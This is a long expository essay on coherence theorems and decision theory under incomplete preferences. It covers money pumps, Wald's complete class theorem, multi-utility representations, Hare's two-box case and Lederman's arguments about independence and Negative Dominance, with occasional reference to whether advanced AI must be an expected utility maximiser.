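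Thornley, who criticised this literature in 2023, says the paper's derivation ignores completeness. It moves from the absence of cycles to transitivity, and then to a total order, which ranks every pair. We can measure both steps by counting patterns of strict preference. For each pair of the three cities, an agent can prefer the first, the second, or neither, which makes 27 patterns.

| Requirement | Patterns that meet it |
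|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| No cycles | 25 |
| Transitive strict preferences | 19 |
| Some utility function fits, with ties allowed | 13 |
| Every pair strictly ranked | 6 |

Avoiding the drive in circles rules out only two patterns. Six others have no cycle but aren't transitive, such as preferring Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to Palo Alto but having no preference between Berkeley and Palo Alto. Another six are transitive but fit no utility function. In these, the agent prefers one city to another and has no preference between the third and either of them, as with the two eggs and the album.

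A full derivation would also need an argument for continuity. Bales (2023) writes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a guaranteed loss. He describes an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather keep B than accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk in return each time.

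### Alice's apples

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes the losses from circular preferences as one instance of a large family of "coherence theorems". He wrote the essay to explain why we should expect a sufficiently advanced AI to look like an expected utility maximiser. Much of it consists of worked examples.

In one of them, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. She gave 4 apples for each orange she got, but received 2 and 3 apples for the oranges she traded away, so no single relative price fits all her trades. Yudkowsky claims more generally that when no set of relative prices fits a trader's deals, the trader could have rearranged them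 to end up with more fruit.

This is a good argument against trading as Alice does, but an agent can avoid trading that way and still have gaps in its preferences. Suppose Bob prefers an orange to 2 apples, prefers 5 apples to an orange, and has no preference between an orange and 3 or 4 apples. At one stall he can trade an orange for 4 apples, and at another he can trade 3 apples for an orange. If he turns down both trades, he misses a free apple. He can avoid that mistake without deciding what an orange is worth, because the two trades together leave him with the same number of oranges and one more apple, which he prefers to what he has.

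Yudkowsky's treatment of the Allais preferences also starts from someone who has ranked the options. She prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A switch is set to the certain $1 million, and a coin toss will decide whether she gets to play. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to move it back. She pays both times because she has strict preferences, whereas someone with no preference at either point would have no reason to pay.

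Yudkowsky concludes in the essay that not looking like an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". He grants in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not what a mathematician would count as proofs. For the real argument, he cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers on AI cite as coherence theorems, including Wald's complete class theorem, and argued that none of them supports the first premise of the coherence argument.

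### Representation, belief and betting

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect a set of axioms with a numerical representation, and have no premise or conclusion about losses. The same is true of a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In their framework an agent has preferences between propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and acts are among the propositions. They assume that the agent's ranking of propositions is complete and transitive. They also assume that if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other is true" falls between them in the ranking. Someone who would rather learn that she is getting the egg than that she is getting nothing should place "I am getting the egg or nothing" in between. With some further conditions, there are a probability function P and a desirability function D such that,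 for incompatible propositions X and Y with positive probability,

D(X or Y) = [P(X)·D(X) + P(Y)·D(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The desirability of a proposition is then the weighted average desirability of the ways it could come true. The derivation assumes completeness, so it can't show what would go wrong without it. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go further and argue that representation theorems cannot justify maximising expected utility as a rule of rationality.

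Other results on the list concern belief. *On expected utility, part 4* (Carlsmith, 2022) treats Cox's theorem and the Dutch book theorems as attempts to justify the probabilities in expected utility theory. The physicist Richard Cox assumed that a real number measures how plausible each proposition is, given the evidence. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of B and that of A given B. With some technical conditions, these assumptions imply that we can rescale the numbers to obey the rules of probability. The theorem has no consequences for preferences, and its assumption that every plausibility is a real number is itself a kind of completeness.

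Dutch book theorems do concern losses. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. This person is offered 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple. They calculate an expected value of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accept, so they lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

A more elaborate book concerns conditional probability. A bookmaker sells and buys three kinds of ticket, each of which can pay $1:

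- A ticket on Q costs 60 cents.
- A ticket on P, with the price refunded if Q does not happen, costs 70 cents.
- A ticket on P and Q together costs 20 cents.

The last price should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A customer can sell the bookmaker ten of each of the first two tickets and buy ten of the third. Whether or not P happens, the customer then gains $4 if Q does not happen and $1 if it does.

The general theorem is that someone who will buy and sell any bet at the same price can be made to lose money for sure exactly when those prices violate the laws of probability. Someone with imprecise beliefs might refuse to quote a single price, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them. Even a person with coherent betting prices can have gaps in her preferences, because the theorem doesn't constrain how she ranks the prizes. The woman may be sure that a coin is fair and still have no preference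 between the egg and the album.

### The complete class theorem

Wald, a statistician, wanted to compare rules for acting on data when the hypotheses have no given probabilities. His theorem is about policies, which specify what an agent will do after each observation it might make. We can describe a policy by its average payoff in each possible state of the world. A class of policies is complete in Wald's sense if every policy outside the class is dominated by some policy inside it. This is unrelated to the completeness of preferences.

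Suppose there are finitely many states and policies, and the agent can randomise between policies. Then a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states. The following payoffs, in units of utility, give an example.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on rain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bet on dry** | 0 | 3 |
| **Play safe** | 1 | 1 |
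| **Toss a fair coin between the bets** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Tossing the coin pays more on average than playing safe, whether or not it rains. Let p be the probability of rain. Betting on rain is worth 3p, betting on dry is worth 3(1 − p), and playing safe is worth 1. At least one of the bets is always worth 1.5 or more, so playing safe is never best. Betting on rain is best when p is at least ½, and betting on dry is best when p is at most ½. At exactly ½ the two bets tie, and so does every random mixture of them. The undominated policies are therefore exactly those that are best for some value of p.

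The theorem also applies when the agent observes something before betting. Suppose it sees a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time in either kind of weather. Betting as the forecast suggests pays 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average whether it rains or not. This policy is undominated, and it is best when the agent's initial probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8. Bayesian updating gives the same limits. An agent that starts at 0.7 and sees a dry forecast lowers its probability of rain to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 37 per cent, and bets on dry. One that starts at 0.9 lowers it only to about 69 per cent and bets on rain despite the forecast. An agent with an undominated policy therefore acts as if it had a prior and updated it, even if it doesn't know Bayes' rule.

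This is an impressive result because the probabilities follow from the theorem rather than being assumed. The utilities, however, are assumed, since the table already contains a number for every payoff, and those numbers rank all the payoffs.

### When the agent has not ranked the prizes

Suppose a winning bet now pays the egg and playing safe pays the album. The woman prefers either prize to nothing but has no preference between them. To decide whether tossing the coin still dominates playing safe, she has to compare a 50 per cent chance of the egg with the album. In the first table, tossing the coin was better because half of 3 is more than 1. Now she might prefer the album or have no preference between the two, so we can't conclude from her preferences that the coin is better.

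The proof of the theorem fails in the woman's case for the same reason. In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states. A line separates the available points from those that would be better in every state, and the slope of the line gives the agent's probabilities. The woman has no single number for the egg or for the album, so her policies can't be plotted as points, and the theorem, though still true, doesn't apply to her.

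### What survives without completeness

We can recover part of the result if we again represent her with two utility functions, and say she has a preference between two lotteries only when both functions rank them the same way by expected utility. One function assigns 3 to the egg and 1 to the album, the other assigns 1 to the egg and 3 to the album, and both assign 0 to getting nothing. We then give each combination of a state and a utility function its own column.

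| | Rain, egg-favouring | Dry, egg-favouring | Rain, album-favouring | Dry, album-favouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet on rain** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Bet on dry** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Toss a coin** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Play safe** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

One plan dominates another here if it does at least as well in every column and better in at least one. Tossing the coin no longer dominates playing safe, because playing safe does better in the last two columns. With equal weights on the four columns, playing safe scores 2 and every other plan scores 1. With 45 per cent on each of the first two columns and 5 per cent on each of the others, playing safe scores 1.2 and every other plan scores 1.4. Each plan is therefore best for some weights.

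This holds for any number of columns, by the supporting hyperplane theorem. Suppose x is an undominated plan in a convex set of available plans, meaning that the set contains every random mixture of its members. Let B be the set of all points, available or not, that beat x in every column. B is also convex, and it shares no point with the set of available plans because x is undominated. Two convex sets that don't overlap can be separated by a line in two dimensions or a hyperplane in more. The equation of this boundary gives a weight for each column, and under these weights no available plan has a higher total than x. None of the weights can be negative, because B extends upwards without limit in every column and a negative weight would put some of its points on the wrong side of the boundary.

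The result depends on the mixtures. If the agent in the rain example could not toss a coin, playing safe for (1, 1) would be undominated, but no weights would make it the best option.

So an agent with gaps in its preferences that avoids dominated plans will always look as if it maximises some weighted sum. Carlsmith discusses a similar argument for making consistent trade-offs between goods and between possible worlds. But the result falls short of an expected utility function in two ways.

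The weights need not separate into probabilities for the states and a fixed compromise between the utility functions. For example, the egg can get more weight when it rains and the album more when it is dry. A single utility function that reproduced the plan would then have to assign the prizes different values in different states, which Savage's P3 rules out.

The other, which matters more, is that the theorem supplies weights for one set of available plans, and another set may need different weights. Suppose the woman would take the egg if offered the egg or the album, and the album if offered the album or the egg plus a dollar. Neither choice is dominated. But if a dollar is worth 0.1 on both utility functions, the first choice requires a weight of at least 0.5 on the egg-favouring function and the second requires a weight of at most 0.475, so no single set of weights fits both.

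A defender of expected utility might reply that an agent's whole life is one big decision problem. If the woman faces both choices and keeps whatever she picks, she ends up with an egg and an album. She could have had both and a dollar by picking the album first and the egg with the dollar second. Her plan for the two choices together is dominated, for much the same reason as Alice's trades. The reply is right about choices that an agent will face and can plan for together, but it doesn't extend to choices of which she will face only one. Completeness and transitivity constrain what she would do in each of them, but if she faces only one, she loses nothing by using different weights for each.

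### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond came closer to deriving completeness itself. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, starts from behaviour in decision trees, diagrams that branch at the agent's choices, at chance events with known probabilities, and at uncertain states of the world. He requires three things of an agent:

- At every choice in every tree, it is willing to take at least one of the options.
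- What it is willing to do at any point is the same as if the tree had started there.
- The consequences it is willing to end up with depend only on which consequences are available, and not on the shape of the tree.

He called behaviour that meets the last condition consequentialist. He showed that these conditions imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, and that adding continuity yields expected utility.

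If weakly preferring x to y means being willing to take x when x and y are the only options, then completeness is trivial given the first condition, as it is under other behavioural definitions of preference. The real restriction is then transitivity instead, and Hammond's trees provide an argument for it.

Suppose the woman's choices show her usual gap, so that when offered all three items she is willing to take the album or the egg with a dollar, but not the plain egg. Now she faces the same options in two steps. She can take the egg with a dollar, or decline it and then choose between the plain egg and the album. She must be willing to decline, because otherwise she could never reach the album. After declining, she must be willing to take the plain egg, because she would be if the tree had started there. So she is willing to end up with the plain egg in the two-step tree but not when she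 chooses from all three at once, which violates the last of Hammond's conditions.

She can satisfy his conditions by always taking the album over the plain egg, or by always taking the egg with a dollar over the album. Either way, her behaviour no longer shows the pattern of a gap.

The argument depends on the requirement that she treat each choice as if the tree had started there. If she remembers declining the egg plus a dollar, she can refuse the plain egg for that reason and take the album. She then avoids the bad outcome without ranking the egg against the album, but she violates Hammond's condition, because she could have taken either one if that choice had come first. His theorem shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences must let its history or the shape of the tree affect its choices. That is a real objection if one thinks only the future should matter, but it doesn't make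 the agent's strategy dominated.

Hammond regards his later work as an advance on the 1988 paper. In it, he calls preferences prerational if they meet a condition that he explains in terms of avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. Only complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence meet this condition.

### What Thornley's critics get right

Part of the dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on an explanatory website, uses the term for results about dominated strategies and also for results that map an agent's coherent decisions or beliefs onto a mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a coherence theorem in this sense, so it is odd to deny that coherence theorems exist.

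A modest theorem about losses is also easy to prove. Suppose that for any two situations, an agent has a price it would pay to move from one to the other, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose also that no round trip can extract money from it. Then if it would pay to move from one situation to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to go back to the first, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. This is a substantive conclusion about how an agent's choices fit together. But the theorem assumes that the agent has a price for every move, so it does not cover agents that lack a price for some moves.

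Completeness is too significant an assumption to leave out when the question is whether an agent has a utility function. Someone who has not ranked the egg and the album could read Yudkowsky's essay and believe that mathematicians have proved she will waste her money. Critics add that nobody lists every assumption when they summarise a theorem in English, and that completeness is a mild one to omit. It was mild for Wald's purposes, because he was comparing statistical procedures and could start with a number for how bad each error was.

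A different objection is that avoiding dominated strategies is too easy. A rock never pursues one, since it doesn't want anything. The fewer strict preferences an agent has, the fewer ways it can do worse by its own standards, so an agent with many preference gaps may avoid dominated strategies just by caring about less. This is a good reason not to treat avoiding them as a sign of competence. But a powerful agent could have firm preferences about almost everything and a gap between two prizes, and Wald's theorem would not apply to it either.

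Other arguments might still justify completeness. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* reports no complete justification of the usual axioms by generalised Dutch books. The closest it mentions is Stuart Armstrong's result that immunity to a generalised money pump is equivalent to all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity. Bales, who treats preferences as dispositions to choose, suspects that an exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI system's behaviour. Whether such arguments work depends on which trades an agent with incomplete preferences would accept, and Wald's theorem does not settle that.

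Critics have also suggested a weaker coherence theorem, on which an agent with gaps in its preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and maximised it throughout that game. The hyperplane result supports something close to this, provided that the agent can also pick weighted mixtures of its utility functions. If such an agent plays one game without blundering, we can find weights that explain everything it did. But those weights may not predict what it will do in the next game if it picks again.

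## Two boxes and a dollar: choosing under risk when some outcomes are not ranked

An agent that picks a utility function before each game needs a set of functions to pick from. Economists have worked out when such a set describes an agent's preferences, by keeping von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms and dropping only completeness. Most of expected utility theory still holds without it. It is harder to say what the agent should do when it must gamble on prizes it hasn't ranked.

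### One function loses the gaps

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that an agent choosing among lotteries over finitely many prizes still has a utility function if it satisfies the remaining axioms, but the function works in only one direction. For any lotteries X and Y,

if X ≻ Y, then EU(X) > EU(Y).

A single function does this for every pair. If the agent's preferences are complete, the reverse also holds, so we can infer them from the function's values. If they are incomplete, we can't, because the function also ranks pairs of lotteries that the agent doesn't rank.

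The woman's first function assigns 3 to the egg and 1 to the album, her second assigns the reverse, and both assign 0.1 to a dollar. Adding them gives a single function that assigns 4 to each item and 0.2 to a dollar. It fits her one strict preference, but like any single function it implies attitudes she doesn't have, here indifference between the egg and the album. A second woman who really was indifferent between them could have the same function.

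If she maximises the sum, she will never choose one option when she prefers another on offer. She can therefore safely use the function to choose, but it represents her preferences poorly. It also excludes some options she would find acceptable. If offered the album or the egg with a dollar, she could take either, but maximising the sum allows only the egg with the dollar.

Aumann (1964) reported, in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or if the agent's preferences meet a stronger continuity condition.

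### A set of functions keeps them

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested in 1944 that an agent with gaps might have a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They thought it more complicated and less satisfactory than a single number, and they left it undeveloped. Aumann wrote that he could not see how to work it out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, did so by using a set of utility functions, U:

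X ≽ Y if and only if EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every function u in U.

They proved that an agent with transitive preferences has such a set exactly when it satisfies independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. Their continuity axiom concerns two sequences of lotteries that each approach a limit. If the agent weakly prefers every lottery in the first sequence to its counterpart in the second, it must weakly prefer the first limit to the second. The theorem holds for any finite set of prizes and for many infinite sets.

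The agent is indifferent between lotteries X and Y if every function gives them the same expected utility. It strictly prefers X to Y if every function gives X at least as much expected utility as Y and some function gives X more. It has a gap between them if one function gives X more and another gives Y more. An agent with complete preferences is the special case in which one function is enough.

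The traveller who could not place Bangkok precisely between Amsterdam and Cardiff fits this theorem. Two functions capture her gap, which ran from a 60 to a 90 per cent chance of Cardiff. Both assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, but one assigns 0.6 to Bangkok and the other 0.9. Here are three lotteries she might face:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| **Bangkok for certain** | 0.6 | 0.9 |
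| **Even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam** | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| **40 per cent chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Bangkok for certain has the highest expected utility on both functions, so she prefers it to either of the others. The functions disagree about the other two lotteries, so she has a preference gap there. When her utility for Bangkok was exactly ¾, she had to prefer the 40 per cent chance of Cardiff to the even chance of Bangkok. Now she need not, because the even chance of Bangkok is worth between a 30 and a 45 per cent chance of Cardiff. The theory still constrains her preferences despite the gap, since she must prefer a 50 per cent chance of Cardiff to the even chance of Bangkok.

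Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences, so the representation doesn't support treating the functions as separate selves who have to reach agreement. If we added a third function on which Bangkok is worth 0.75, the traveller's preferences would stay the same, because the third function ranks two lotteries the same way whenever the first two agree on them. Dubra and colleagues proved that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set through rescaling, adding constants, mixing and taking limits. For the traveller, the range from 0.6 to 0.9 is fixed, and we can use whichever functions within it are convenient, as long as we include both ends.

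Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, joined the two approaches by showing that we can choose the set so that every function in it also has Aumann's one-way property. The agent then strictly prefers X to Y exactly when every function gives X the higher expected utility. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, extended the idea to acts with quantum consequences.

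So an agent doesn't need complete preferences to calculate expected utilities. It can calculate with every utility function in its set and rule out any option it likes less than another. But several options may remain, and independence, the axiom that makes these calculations possible, has some surprising consequences for an agent whose preferences have gaps.

### Hare's two boxes

The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a test case in *Take the sugar* (2010) using two unspecified items, which here can be the egg and the album. A coin toss decides which item goes in the left of two opaque boxes, and the other goes in the right. Someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box while the woman watches. She may take one box.

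| | Egg on the left | Egg on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the left box** | egg | album |
| **Take the right box** | album and $1 | egg and $1 |

She may certainly take the right box. Hare's question is whether she must.

The odds suggest that she must take the right box. The left box gives her an even chance of the egg or the album, and the right box gives her the same chances with a dollar added. In a simpler game, one box is equally likely to hold the egg or the album, and she can take it with or without a dollar. It would be silly to refuse the dollar there. Both games offer her the same choice of odds, so if the odds of each outcome determine what she may do, she must take the dollar in both.

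This reasoning supports a rule that Hare calls prospectism, which permits an option exactly when it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion of the agent's preferences. On the egg-favouring function, the left box is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 and the right box is worth 2.1. The album-favouring function gives the same totals. Every other completion also ranks each item higher with the dollar than without it, so the left box never has the highest expected utility.

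But suppose she considers each way the boxes could be filled. If the egg is on the left, she is choosing between the egg and the album with a dollar. If the egg is on the right, she is choosing between the album and the egg with a dollar. She has no preference in either case. She therefore knows that she wouldn't prefer the right box if she could see inside, so it seems odd that she should have to take it just because she can't.

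Hare based a second rule, deferentialism, on this thought. It lets her use a different completion for each possible arrangement of the contents, so she can use the egg-favouring function if the egg is on the left and the album-favouring one if the album is. The left box is then worth 3 in both cases and the right box only 1.1, so she may take the left.

The stakes can be higher than a dollar. A review of Hare's later book *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a choice between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. You might have no preference when you know which person is where, but you might also have to choose without knowing.

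### Competitiveness

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, side with the argument from outcomes. They call an action competitive if, in every state of the world, its outcome is not worse than that of any alternative. Their principle, Competitiveness, is that all such actions are permissible. Taking either box is competitive, so the woman may choose either one.

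The principle applies only when the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely each state is. Otherwise it would justify a fatalist who ignores an air-raid siren because he will either die or survive, and in either case would rather not spend the time in a shelter. Sheltering changes his chance of dying, so "I die" and "I survive" are the wrong states to use.

Bales and colleagues also answer a second argument from Hare for taking the right box, which is that the dollar is a reason to take it and the woman has no reason to take the left. They reply that we can't split outcomes into parts and count the parts as reasons. Suppose a man's house has burnt down and a charity offers him one of two boxes. One box contains a voucher for a shop that sells suits, the other a voucher for a shop that sells casual clothes, and a coin toss decides which voucher goes where. The right box also gets a dollar.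 If the coin lands heads, each box gets a suit as well.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Right box** | suit-shop voucher, suit, $1 | casual voucher, $1 |
| **Left box** | casual voucher, suit | suit-shop voucher |

Both boxes give him the same chance of each voucher and the same chance of a suit, but the right box also has the dollar. However, only the left box can give him the casual voucher together with a suit, which he would far prefer to any outcome with the suit-shop voucher. He should take the left box, even though counting the reasons separately favours the right.

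That answers the argument from the count but not the argument from the odds, because the charity's boxes offer different chances of different whole outcomes, whereas in Hare's case each whole outcome on the left has an equally likely and strictly better counterpart on the right.

Their other objection is that prospectism is too sensitive to the exact odds. Suppose a die puts the egg in the left box with probability 5/6. Prospectism then permits the woman to leave the dollar, although in the one-box game she must take it however likely the egg is. They find this mismatch surprising. It seems less surprising given that the left box now offers her a much better chance of the egg. On the egg-favouring function, the left box is worth about 2.67 and the right box about 1.43. When the odds are even, the left box has no such advantage.

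### Stochastic dominance

One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. A coin toss that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails dominates one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though it pays less on tails. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rational agents prefer dominant gambles even when they have not ranked all the outcomes. The right box dominates the left, so on their view the woman must prefer it.

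They first argue against the idea that she may defer to what she would think if she could see inside the boxes. Suppose a person can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She knows that if she were fully informed, she would prefer one of the bets to not betting. It doesn't follow that she may bet now, since both bets might be bad. So deference fails for some attitudes, and its defenders need to explain why it should hold for a lack of preference.

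Another defence of the left box is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they lead to, so that states in which she prefers neither outcome should count for nothing. Taken as a general rule, this leads her in a circle. Consider three gambles on three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First gamble** | egg and $1 | album | egg |
| **Second gamble** | egg | egg and $1 | album |
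| **Third gamble** | album | egg | egg and $1 |

In state 1 she prefers the first gamble to the second, and in the other two states she has no preference, so by this rule she prefers the first gamble overall. In the same way, she prefers the second to the third and the third to the first, yet all three give her identical odds. The example also undermines a stronger principle that Bales and colleagues find attractive, which requires an agent to take a competitive action whenever some of its options are competitive and others are not. It does not undermine competitiveness itself, which only permits actions and never requires them.

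To refute Competitiveness as well, Francis and Gustafsson start from gambles that involve no gaps. The woman prefers the egg to nothing. If she can win the egg on a fair coin toss, she shouldn't mind whether she wins on heads or tails. The same goes for the album. They then use the Sure-Thing Principle, which, like Savage's P2, lets her ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Again, the three states are equally likely.

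| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | egg | album | nothing |
| **Gamble 2** | nothing | album | egg |
| **Gamble 3** | album | nothing | egg |
| **Gamble 4** | album | egg | nothing |

Each row differs from the one above only in moving one prize to a state that had none, so she is indifferent between neighbouring rows. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both have the same outcome in state 3, so she can ignore that state. She must therefore also be indifferent between getting the egg in state 1 and the album in state 2, and getting the album in state 1 and the egg in state 2.

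This means she should be indifferent between the left box and a box with the egg and the album swapped. The right box is better than the swapped box in both states, because it holds the same item plus a dollar. So she must prefer the right box to the left.

This argument is strong because it doesn't require her to compare an egg with an album. A defender of Competitiveness has to give up transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle, or the harmless-looking claim that she doesn't mind whether heads or tails wins her the egg. The Sure-Thing Principle is the one most likely to be rejected, since people with Allais's preferences already violate it.

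### Mira's marbles and matchsticks

Another argument against Competitiveness doesn't use the Sure-Thing Principle. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for different reasons. She would trade a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she has no preference about whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, two marbles for five matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. While the numbers are small, each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither seeks nor avoids risk, so she values a gamble over marbles alone at the average number of marbles it yields.

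She can choose between two games that depend on the same coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails, for an average gain of zero. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. She should prefer the marble game. But on heads, the marble game leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than the matchstick game, and on tails, with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks. Whichever way the coin lands, she prefers neither game's result to the other's, so Competitiveness permits her to choose the matchstick game.

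Stranger still, Deferentialism allows Mira to turn down a coin toss involving only matchsticks, in which she would win a hundred on heads and lose one on tails. She can use a function that gives matchsticks a weight of 0.001 if the coin lands heads and 0.999 if it lands tails. The gain then counts for 0.1 and the loss for almost 1. Lederman concludes that people drawn to the argument from outcomes should look for a weaker principle than Competitiveness.

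His candidate is Negative Dominance, the principle that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. When preferences are complete, hardly anyone would deny this, since it then means that a gamble can't be better if its best outcome is no better than the other's worst. Negative Dominance also allows the woman to take the dollar, because she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, although the two occur in different states.

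In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles if a coin lands heads, and gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks if it lands tails. On average she gains one of each, and she would gladly accept one of each for certain. But she prefers neither outcome to what she already has, so Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer playing to not playing.

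Independence implies that she should. In the derivation, (4, −2) means a gain of four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles, and (0, 0) is what she has now.

1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0), since only matchsticks are at stake and the average is zero. The same is true of an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and a roll of a four-sided die that yields (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
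3. Improve two of the prizes by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers this improved die roll to (0, 0).
4. Now regroup its four prizes. Two of them, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of either is worth (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, so an even chance of either is worth (4, −2).
5. By independence again, she is indifferent between the improved die roll and an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.
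6. So she prefers the Hard Game to (0, 0), which contradicts Negative Dominance.

At each step, Mira either averages amounts of one kind of thing or notices that getting more of one kind and no less of the other is an improvement, so she never compares marbles with matchsticks.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that the conflict depends little on the details. Mira can have preferences about many trades, as long as there are some positive numbers *a* and *b* such that she has no preference about giving up *b*/2 marbles to gain *a* matchsticks, and none about giving up *a*/2 matchsticks to gain *b* marbles. She also does not have to value each extra marble equally or be neutral about risk. It is enough that some odds would make her indifferent to a gamble on marbles alone, that each such gamble is worth some definite number of marbles between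 its best and worst prizes, and that the same holds for matchsticks.

The proof requires her incompleteness to be rich, meaning that she has no preference about either of two trades in opposite directions, but some mixture of them would be a clear gain. It would not apply if she had gaps about giving up marbles for matchsticks but definite preferences about every trade of matchsticks for marbles. It is hard to see why someone who loves marbles and matchsticks independently would have such lopsided preferences.

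### Three ways out

Mira could give up Negative Dominance and keep independence, which also keeps the representation by a set of functions. She then has to prefer the Hard Game, which Lederman argues is strange. If she can choose between what she has and either of the game's two prizes, she has no preference among the three. But if she is offered a coin toss between the prizes instead, she must prefer the toss to what she has, even though she doesn't enjoy tossing coins and isn't using the coin to avoid a decision. He objects that she would have to care about some feature of the gamble as a whole, in addition to the prizes she might win.

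Francis and Gustafsson see nothing strange in this. They describe a job offer with two options. One is $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday, and the other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed terms are better on both counts. Someone who values money and holiday linearly could prefer the fixed terms for that reason, even if she doesn't prefer them to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. Her preference would be based on money and holiday, which are what make any of the packages attractive. On this view, Negative Dominance gets the priorities wrong because it is based on overall rankings and leaves out the considerations behind them.

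This largely explains Mira's preference for the Hard Game, but Lederman replies that the averages leave out which gains and losses occur together. A coin toss between gaining four of each and losing two of each has the same averages as the Hard Game, yet it seems a much easier choice. In the Hard Game, Mira will receive one of two lopsided trades, neither of which she wanted, and never the average.

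Her preference also looks less strange under a rule inspired by the philosopher Isaac Levi, on which an option is permissible only if it is best on at least one of her functions. If a matchstick has weight a and a marble has weight b, both positive, the two prizes are worth 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a. These add up to 2a + 2b, so at least one prize is always worth more than 0. She is therefore not permitted to stay as she is when both prizes are on offer, and it is no surprise that she welcomes a toss between them. But she is permitted to stay as she is when offered either prize alone, and it is hard to see why offering both should change that.

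If she keeps Negative Dominance instead, she must give up independence. Lederman proposes replacing it with two rules. If she has ranked every pair of prizes in a gamble, she values the gamble at its average, and she always prefers a gamble to any other that it stochastically dominates. Under these rules, she should play the easy game and, in Hare's case, take the dollar. The rules are consistent with Negative Dominance, so she need not prefer the Hard Game.

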